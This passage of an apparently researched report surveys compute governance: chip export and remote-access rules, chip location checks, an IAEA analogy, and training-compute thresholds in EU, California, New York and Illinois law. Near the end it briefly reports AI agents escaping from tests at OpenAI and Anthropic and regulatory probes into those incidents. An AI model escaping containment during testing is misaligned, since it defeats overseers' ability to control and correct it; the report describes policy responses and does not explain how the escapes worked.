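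That rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and formally rescinded the Diffusion rule. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will give certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence if it later rents that much capacity to them.

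Unless the recipient has an American parent company, exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule dropped the Diffusion rule's standing control on model weights. Five months earlier, Commerce had used a private letter to restrict two models.

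The rule's legal basis is uncertain, since BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such services but has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS can reply that it is controlling what happens to the chips, but this argument is stronger for a new shipment than for chips that a foreign data centre bought lawfully and has not moved.

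BIS also maintains that rentals in which a Chinese company was the main user of the data centre have been illegal since 2023. Companies that relied on the earlier advice have a reasonable complaint. Congress may settle the question for the future. In early December its leaders agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports. The act has provisions on remote access and would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The defence bill had not yet passed.

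### Identity checks: law abroad, a proposal at home

Several proposals would require cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks must. BIS proposed one such rule in January 2024 under emergency powers. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have applied to American cloud providers and their foreign resellers. The government had not finalised it by March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

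The November 2026 rule gets a similar result abroad by pressuring chip sellers. A seller must find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including whether a company from a listed country owns or controls any of them. If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes the seller knew about a violation. Data centres that were already renting large amounts of capacity to such companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

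National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. The rule therefore does not apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, although the 2024 proposal would have required providers to identify such a customer.

An identity check also provides little information about what a customer is doing. The November rule exempts data centres that provide the capacity only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. Somebody has to confirm that the chips are used for nothing else, but a cloud company may have promised its customers not to inspect what they run.

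### Reports on large clusters: a lapsed law and a plan

Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to report the location and computing power of any cluster in a single data centre that could do more than 10^20 operations a second and had very fast connections between its chips. That requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order, and the federal government has not replaced it with another general one. But BIS now gets monthly reports on chips going to American-owned recipients in the five newly restricted countries. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

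Converting the American thresholds into H100s shows how different their aims were.

| Rule | Threshold | Approximate number of H100s | Duty above the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | 10^20 operations a second in one data centre | 50,000 | Report the cluster | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion rule | 26.9 million TPP per customer per year | 1,700 | Get an export licence | BIS never enforced it and has rescinded it |
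| Remote access rule | 12 million TPP available to companies from listed countries | 758 | Get a licence to supply or keep using the chips | In force since 19 November 2026 |

At the speed in the earlier example, 50,000 chips could do 10^26 FLOP in about two months, so the 2023 order was aimed at frontier training. A cluster of 758 chips would need more than ten years, so a threshold that low would be a poor way to find frontier developers. It makes sense for denying a rival useful computing power of any kind, including the power to run finished models.

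### Mechanisms in the chip: a pilot that may become law

A trusted server could check a chip's location by timing its replies. Many recent AI chips contain a secret key that can be used to prove their identity. The server sends a signal to the chip, the chip returns a reply signed with that key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers can narrow down the location. The method can confirm that a chip is still near Kuala Lumpur, but not whether the tenant using it is a Malaysian hospital or a company in Beijing.

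Nvidia offered a version of this as optional software. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator asked whether such features could give the United States a back door into secure systems, which Nvidia denies. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its tool so that BIS can audit where the chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia also plans physical inspections.

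Congressional leaders have also agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the defence bill. The act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or some other inventory check for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible, but Nvidia's announcement has weakened that argument.

More ambitious mechanisms are still research proposals. Sastry and colleagues discuss hardware that limits how many chips can work together, chips that officials could disable remotely, and training runs that can start only if several parties approve. These would enforce limits directly, but a remote switch would also attract hackers. If the switch malfunctioned or an attacker gained control of it, it could shut down a hospital's computers along with a dangerous training run.

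### Internationally verified limits: a proposal

A country that limits AI training will worry that its rivals are not doing the same. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) considers an international body that would track chips and check whether developers use them as they claim. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for such an agency. No government has yet accepted binding limits on training that foreign inspectors can check.

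In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check developers' records of how they trained their models. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would pick some chips, retrieve their snapshots and repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the recorded process produced those weights. They would also need a register of chips, because the method cannot detect training on chips they do not know about.

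Repeating a few stretches of a training run takes far less computation than repeating all of it. But the inspectors would need either access to some of a developer's most valuable secrets or a secure facility where they could run the checks without taking anything away. Bernabei and colleagues would have the chips record only a few items, such as snapshots of weights and whether a run has passed a compute threshold, and not the training data.

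### How inspectors track fissile material

The model for such a body is usually the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. This material is much harder to obtain than the basic design of a bomb, so it is a good target for control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agree to let the IAEA verify that they do not divert their nuclear material to weapons.

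The system works like the audit of a warehouse. A plant's operator measures its nuclear material and keeps accounts, which the national government reports to the IAEA. Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 350 kg. It should have 1,050 kg. If it finds only 1,045 kg, it has 5 kg of "material unaccounted for". IAEA inspectors visit to check the books, count and weigh containers, and take samples for analysis. Cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

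The IAEA calls the amount of material that might be enough for one bomb a "significant quantity". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). For less enriched uranium it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because someone would have to enrich it further before using it in a weapon. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium within about a year.

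At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1% amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Chips are much easier to account for, since inspectors can count them exactly and each one can have its own identity. The best AI chips also come from a few factories, whereas uranium ore occurs in many countries.

The nuclear system's worst failure involved undeclared material and facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites they visited. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples. A trace of enriched uranium on a cloth can reveal a secret plant. Training a model leaves no comparable trace, so inspectors would have to rely on the chip register, power use and intelligence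 reports.

The comparison with plutonium also fails because the compute needed for a given AI ability falls as developers improve their methods, whereas physics roughly fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs. Counting chips doesn't show how much computing has been done, since 1,000 chips running for ten months can do as much arithmetic as 10,000 running for one. Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips have been doing as well as how many there are.

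Enrichment levels help nuclear inspectors judge what uranium is for, because most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3–5% and a bomb normally needs far more. Chips offer no similar clue, since the same chip can train a frontier model this week and run a bank's lending system the next, and its user may be on another continent. The finished weights are also easy to copy, so if inspectors find an illegal training run too late, they cannot recover the model by seizing the hardware.

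The IAEA's history is discouraging because the agency took so long to set up. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from the first American proposal for international control in 1946 to President Eisenhower's speech that started serious talks, three more to negotiate the IAEA's statute, and another before it took effect. The IAEA still cannot punish a country that cheats, but it can report the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

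### Objections and proposed safeguards

Privacy is a concern because computing records can reveal a company's research plans or a customer's business. Bernabei and colleagues recall the 2016 dispute in which the FBI demanded that Apple help it unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI found another way in before a court could decide, so it remained unclear whether the government can compel such help. Sastry and colleagues recommend technology that lets officials verify one fact, such as the size of a training run, without seeing anything else. Much of this technology still needs research, but ordinary identity checks can start immediately.

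American courts might also limit what officials can collect. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels could not challenge a demand beforehand. The same objection could apply to a cloud company's customer records. The government could probably answer it by using subpoenas that a company can contest before complying.

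A direct limit on training would raise a harder First Amendment question. A developer could compare it to limiting the size of a printing press, and could cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper because it singled out the press. The government would answer that it was regulating a hazardous industrial process, regardless of the model's output. A limit that applied equally to every large run would be easier to defend than one that depended on the views expressed in a model's output, but no court has settled whether training is protected speech.

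Governments that control compute could also gain power over everyone who needs it. Requiring a licence to train models may protect the companies that can afford lawyers, and a government that controls the chips can favour its friends. France's AI Commission complained that Biden's 2023 executive order helped reinforce American dominance. Sastry and colleagues want procedural safeguards for all controls, regular reviews of which technology they cover, and controls imposed in advance only when the risks are serious enough to justify them. Requiring several parties to approve a large training run would also make it harder for one government to abuse its position, though it would let each party block a competitor's run.

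Sastry and colleagues would exempt small amounts of AI compute and all computing unrelated to AI, to protect ordinary users. The November rule's 12-million-TPP threshold is consistent with this, since no student or small business rents 758 H100s. But the rule's licence requirement for the five countries has neither exemption. WilmerHale explains that the requirement depends on the destination, regardless of use, and BIS has removed an exception for small quantities. A Brazilian university may therefore need an American licence for a single server, while an American company in the same city can buy thousands of chips as long as its supplier files monthly reports.

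## How do legal thresholds based on training compute work?

Laws on frontier models set thresholds for the number of operations used to train a model, and the developer does the counting. Export rules on chips are based instead on how fast the hardware can work.

### Counting the operations in one model

A developer can estimate the training compute of most language models from two numbers, both of which it usually knows before training starts. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, nearly all of which are weights. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes during training, and a text counts again each time the model rereads it. Training compute, C, is then roughly:

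C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train a model on one token. The forward pass, which predicts the next token, takes two operations per parameter because the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. The backward pass, which works out how the weights should change, takes about four. Two of these calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and the other two carry the error back to the previous layer of the network.

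Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin. This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but less than half of California's 10^26, so the model brings extra duties under EU law but none under California's frontier law.

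The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these models N should count only the parameters in use. The formula also omits some computation that grows with the length of the text a model processes at once, but in a large model this is usually a small part of the total.

A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that peak they achieve. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a realistic rate might be 40% of the peak, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the rate used in the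 opening example of 50,000 chips.

The Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute that is accurate to within 30%. That margin is small relative to the growth in compute used for the largest runs, which was about fourfold a year in 2024, or 30% in little more than two months. All operations count equally, whatever their precision, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't reduce the compute counted toward a legal threshold.

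### Which operations count

The formula is normally used for pre-training, the long first run on a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, found no agreed standard for what to include in the compute total and noted that published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run.

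The European Commission tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. This includes fine-tuning and generating non-public synthetic data (training examples that a model produces). If a provider generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it should count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. In distillation, it can also leave out the training of the larger "parent" model, even though the smaller model learns from the parent's answers.

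Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The statute gives no rule on synthetic data, distillation or the margin of error. It also does not explain how to count reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate many attempts before they can be scored. Two careful developers could therefore reach different totals for the same model, and near the 10^26 threshold the difference could decide whether the law applies.

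Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* for counting only pre-training compute, for three reasons: the research linking compute to performance uses pre-training compute, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and developers fine-tune the same model so often that recounting each time would be impractical. The second reason has become weaker because developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler also acknowledge that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute. Including these steps in the count would still measure only the compute they use, which may be tiny compared with their effect.

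In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the software firm built its hospital triage tool on Llama 3.1 405B, it would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the model before it took on a provider's duties, and no maker of hospital software is likely to do that. SB 53 probably would not cover the firm either, because it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold.

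### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use training compute to decide which models to examine more closely, and other evidence to decide what the developers must do. They rely on scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors in predicting unfamiliar text fall predictably as training compute rises. Abilities such as writing code or solving equations tend to improve too, though less smoothly, and these improvements can make a model more dangerous.

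Compute thresholds also have practical advantages. A developer must reserve its chips in advance, so it knows before training begins roughly how much compute a model will take. The calculation costs almost nothing, and a cloud company can check the figure from its own records without seeing the developer's code. Developers can't easily evade the threshold, because using less compute with the same methods generally produces a weaker model. A high threshold also spares small developers, as CSET noted.

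Other measures would track risk better than training compute, but they are usually available too late to serve as a first filter. Nobody can test a model's hacking ability until the model exists, and by then someone may be able to steal it. The number of users is known only after release.

Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for a model's ability and an even cruder one for its risk. They would let a threshold trigger notification, testing and some precautions, provided that the developer could drop any precaution that later proved unnecessary. They would base lasting restrictions on the test results. They are unsure which way a threshold should move over time. Regulators might lower it because better algorithms produce the same ability with less compute. They might raise it if models above the threshold turn out to be harmless, or if cheaper chips allow many small developers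 to exceed it.

This is a persuasive case for using compute rather than the alternatives, at least as the initial filter. Its weakness is that nobody has to run the later tests on models below the threshold, so those tests can't catch dangerous models that the filter misses. Heim and Koessler accept that some dangerous models will take little compute to train, and would leave part of that problem to other laws. How well the filter works therefore depends on how many such models there are and whether officials can regulate them another way.

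### The European Union: a presumption that both sides can challenge

The European Union uses two thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's guidelines and is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission generally treats a model above this threshold as general-purpose if the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The threshold is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still qualify.

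Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their models present systemic risk.

The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in the AI Act itself. The Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore classifies it as presenting systemic risk. Its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents,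 cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks these providers must address.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan their compute in advance, the deadline can fall before training has begun. The provider can contest the classification in its notification, for example with benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the leading models, but it must comply with the extra duties while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, not as proof that there is none.

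The presumption becomes easier to rebut as a model ages, because the model is compared with the most advanced ones. Llama 3.1 405B was among the best open models when Meta released it, but a similar model released today would be far behind the most advanced models, and its provider might well persuade the Commission to exempt it.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses and people use it. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new evidence. European officials can therefore add models that the threshold misses and remove models that it wrongly includes, which is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend.

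The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that the threshold was still 10^25 after the July 2026 amendments to the Act. The number of models above it has grown quickly. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 from 12 developers, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026).

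### California: from a veto to SB 53

California's threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report on training runs above that level until President Trump revoked the order. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan, outside audits and a way to shut the model down completely. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised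 models might be just as dangerous.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, also written by Wiener. It keeps the 10^26 threshold that Newsom had criticised but requires much less of developers. They have to explain how they manage catastrophic risk, but the state does not set a standard for how well they must manage it.

SB 53 has two tiers of duties. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, covering basic matters such as intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents, refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not punish safety staff who warn the authorities about serious dangers. "Large" frontier developers, whose revenue including affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties. They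 must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company above the compute threshold has duties under the law but does not face these fines.

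Wiener's bill was tougher before legislators amended it to win over opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, raised the revenue test from $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology now advises the legislature each year on whether the definitions still fit frontier AI, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, and whether outsiders can check.

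California's threshold is more rigid than the EU's as a result. A developer whose model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations is covered even if it can show that the model is unremarkable, and state officials cannot designate an exceptional model that took 9 × 10^25. This rigidity matters less than it would in a stricter law, because publishing a report about a harmless model costs a large company little. It would matter more if the legislature adopted the November 2026 proposals from Newsom's experts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they want the state to set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

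### New York and Illinois follow California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to SB 53. According to Rijo, the act uses the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* also describes similar duties: safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

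New York has gone further on enforcement. When Hochul signed the act, her office announced that the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services would oversee large developers. The act's requirements are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The statute itself sets the threshold, so changing it would ordinarily take a vote of the legislature.

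| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Effect of company size | None on which models are covered | More duties above $500 million in revenue | A $500 million revenue test |
| Can officials add a model below the threshold? | Yes | No | Not under the compute test |
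| Enforcer | The Commission, through its AI Office | The attorney general | The attorney general, with an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can change the number | The Commission, by delegated act | The legislature, on yearly advice | The legislature |

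For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a 3% penalty would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. The American penalties are too small to deter such a company on their own, though a public lawsuit could damage its reputation.

Illinois joined the other two states on 6 July 2026 with a law that uses the same threshold and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. All three laws apply to developers anywhere in the world whose models people in those states can use. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models had passed 10^26 FLOP by then, and that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the analysts are right, a rule that legislators wrote for a few leading companies will soon cover many models that are no longer near the frontier.

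### What officials had enforced by December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, the month it gained its enforcement powers. Mondaq reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content or taken part in informal talks. Another covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The threshold therefore helped determine which companies had to give more detail, which is the use Heim and Koessler had in mind for it.

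The office has little capacity to follow up. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). But most leading developers have agreed on how to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

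The most serious cases concern the AI agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, the Commission asked both companies, among other things, whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that officials could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, though formal proceedings had not begun by early December.

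The Act's text leaves room for both sides to argue over whether it covers models still in testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, which favours the companies. In its guidelines, the Commission treats a model's life as starting with its main pre-training run and expects providers to manage systemic risk from then on, but the guidelines do not bind providers.

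California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI, the main US case against a frontier developer, does not depend on a compute threshold. OpenAI is large enough to fall under SB 53's heaviest duties, but the state had decided that the Hugging Face hack did not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

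## Does training compute still identify the models that need oversight?

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois set their compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, so most of a leading developer's 2026 models fell below it.

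In an explanation published the same day, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic released its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text before the later stages of training. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article, Kaplan thinks algorithms have improved so fast that a model's total training compute is a much poorer guide to its ability than its loss. He adds that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run passing 10^26 FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its own research.

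McCandlish's statement covers most of the models, but the exceptions may be the most powerful ones. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that the totals include reinforcement learning, so counting only pre-training does not explain why they are low. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have taken more than 10^26. Nesov had previously guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, but now thinks they may have about 450 billion active parameters, trained on 60 tokens per parameter. The 6ND formula then gives 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13), or about 7 × 10^25. If the new guess is right, a careful outsider had overestimated the compute fourfold, which suggests that outsiders would struggle to check whether a developer is above California's threshold.

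In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). The company expected future models to be much bigger. They may well have been, but most of the 2026 models still did not reach 10^26 FLOP.

Under California's SB 53, a developer with one model above 10^26 FLOP counts as a frontier developer, but several of its duties, such as publishing release reports, apply only to models above that threshold. The definition of a critical safety incident also refers to frontier models. After the Hugging Face hack, experts advising Governor Newsom proposed in November 2026 that companies report more kinds of incident. If legislators adopted that proposal but kept the threshold, a model trained with 9 × 10^25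 FLOP could escape from a test and its developer would still not have to report it.

### Why less compute now makes a stronger model

Part of the explanation is algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of better training data from that of better recipes for building models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public collection of training text. They trained models using different combinations of the two, then compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

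These models were tiny. The largest took 10^19 FLOP to train, a ten-millionth of California's threshold, and Patel and Han could use only public methods. But the importance of data is a problem for compute thresholds, because a FLOP total is the same whether a developer trains on carefully chosen text or on junk.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports, from Kaplan's figures, that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical pretraining loss. Yet their scores rise from 127 to 142.5 to 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Three successive Claude Sonnet models rise from 130 to 140.5, also with no real change in loss. The compute used for reinforcement learning counts toward California's total, but developers made these large gains without starting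 again with a much larger pretraining run.

Models can also improve after training by using more compute when they run. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and an agent may work for hours. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. A model with 100 billion active parameters that produces 100 million tokens while attacking a computer network therefore uses about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, one five-millionth of 10^26. Generating ten times as many tokens might make the attack succeed without changing the model's training compute.

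Developers also had commercial reasons to keep their training runs small. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less pre-training compute than its predecessor. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of that year, and the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers now use much of their compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so the size of any single run is a weaker indicator of what a company can build.

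### How far a fixed threshold drifts

Suppose a capability costs C₀ operations today and algorithmic efficiency multiplies by g every year. After t years the same capability costs:

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

If training a model with a given ability takes 10^26 operations and efficiency triples each year, the same ability will take 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, three years later. That is below both California's threshold of 10^26 and the EU's threshold of 10^25. A hacking ability that took enough compute in 2026 to bring a developer under California's law could therefore appear in 2029 in a model that neither threshold covers.

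| Efficiency gain per year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Cost after three years | Time until the cost reaches 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 | 1 year |

A threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is a reasonable middle estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, which is a 2.8-fold gain each year. Its range was wide, from about 1.8-fold to more than fivefold.

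The calculation may exaggerate how quickly small developers can catch up, because many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new model design makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If a threefold gain measured at 10^26 FLOP shrinks to a twofold gain at 10^24 FLOP, the compute needed to reach an old capability falls more slowly than the formula implies. Davidson wants AI companies to publish data that would show how large this effect is.

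In November 2026, METR, a non-profit evaluator, reported on how far Anthropic's own AI systems were accelerating its research. It found that Anthropic's capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to a summary in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If so, growth in training compute explains less than half of it. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including the analysis of what might slow progress down, so outsiders cannot fully assess the finding.

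OpenAI's progress appears to have accelerated similarly, but for more mixed reasons. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in smaller part to automation. More compute may therefore still explain a good deal of OpenAI's progress. But a legislature that fixes a threshold for several years assumes that efficiency will improve steadily and fairly slowly, and the evidence from both companies makes that a poor assumption. If efficiency improved twice as fast as in the middle row of the table, the training compute needed for a given capability would fall from 10^26 FLOP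 to the EU's threshold in little more than a year.

### The argument over 10^25

Critics of compute thresholds predicted this problem. Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She cited Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023 that the much smaller Llama 3 8B soon outperformed. Falcon's training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula, and Llama's took about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much. Ball and Ramakrishnan reached a similar view in 2025 and proposed regulating companies rather than models.

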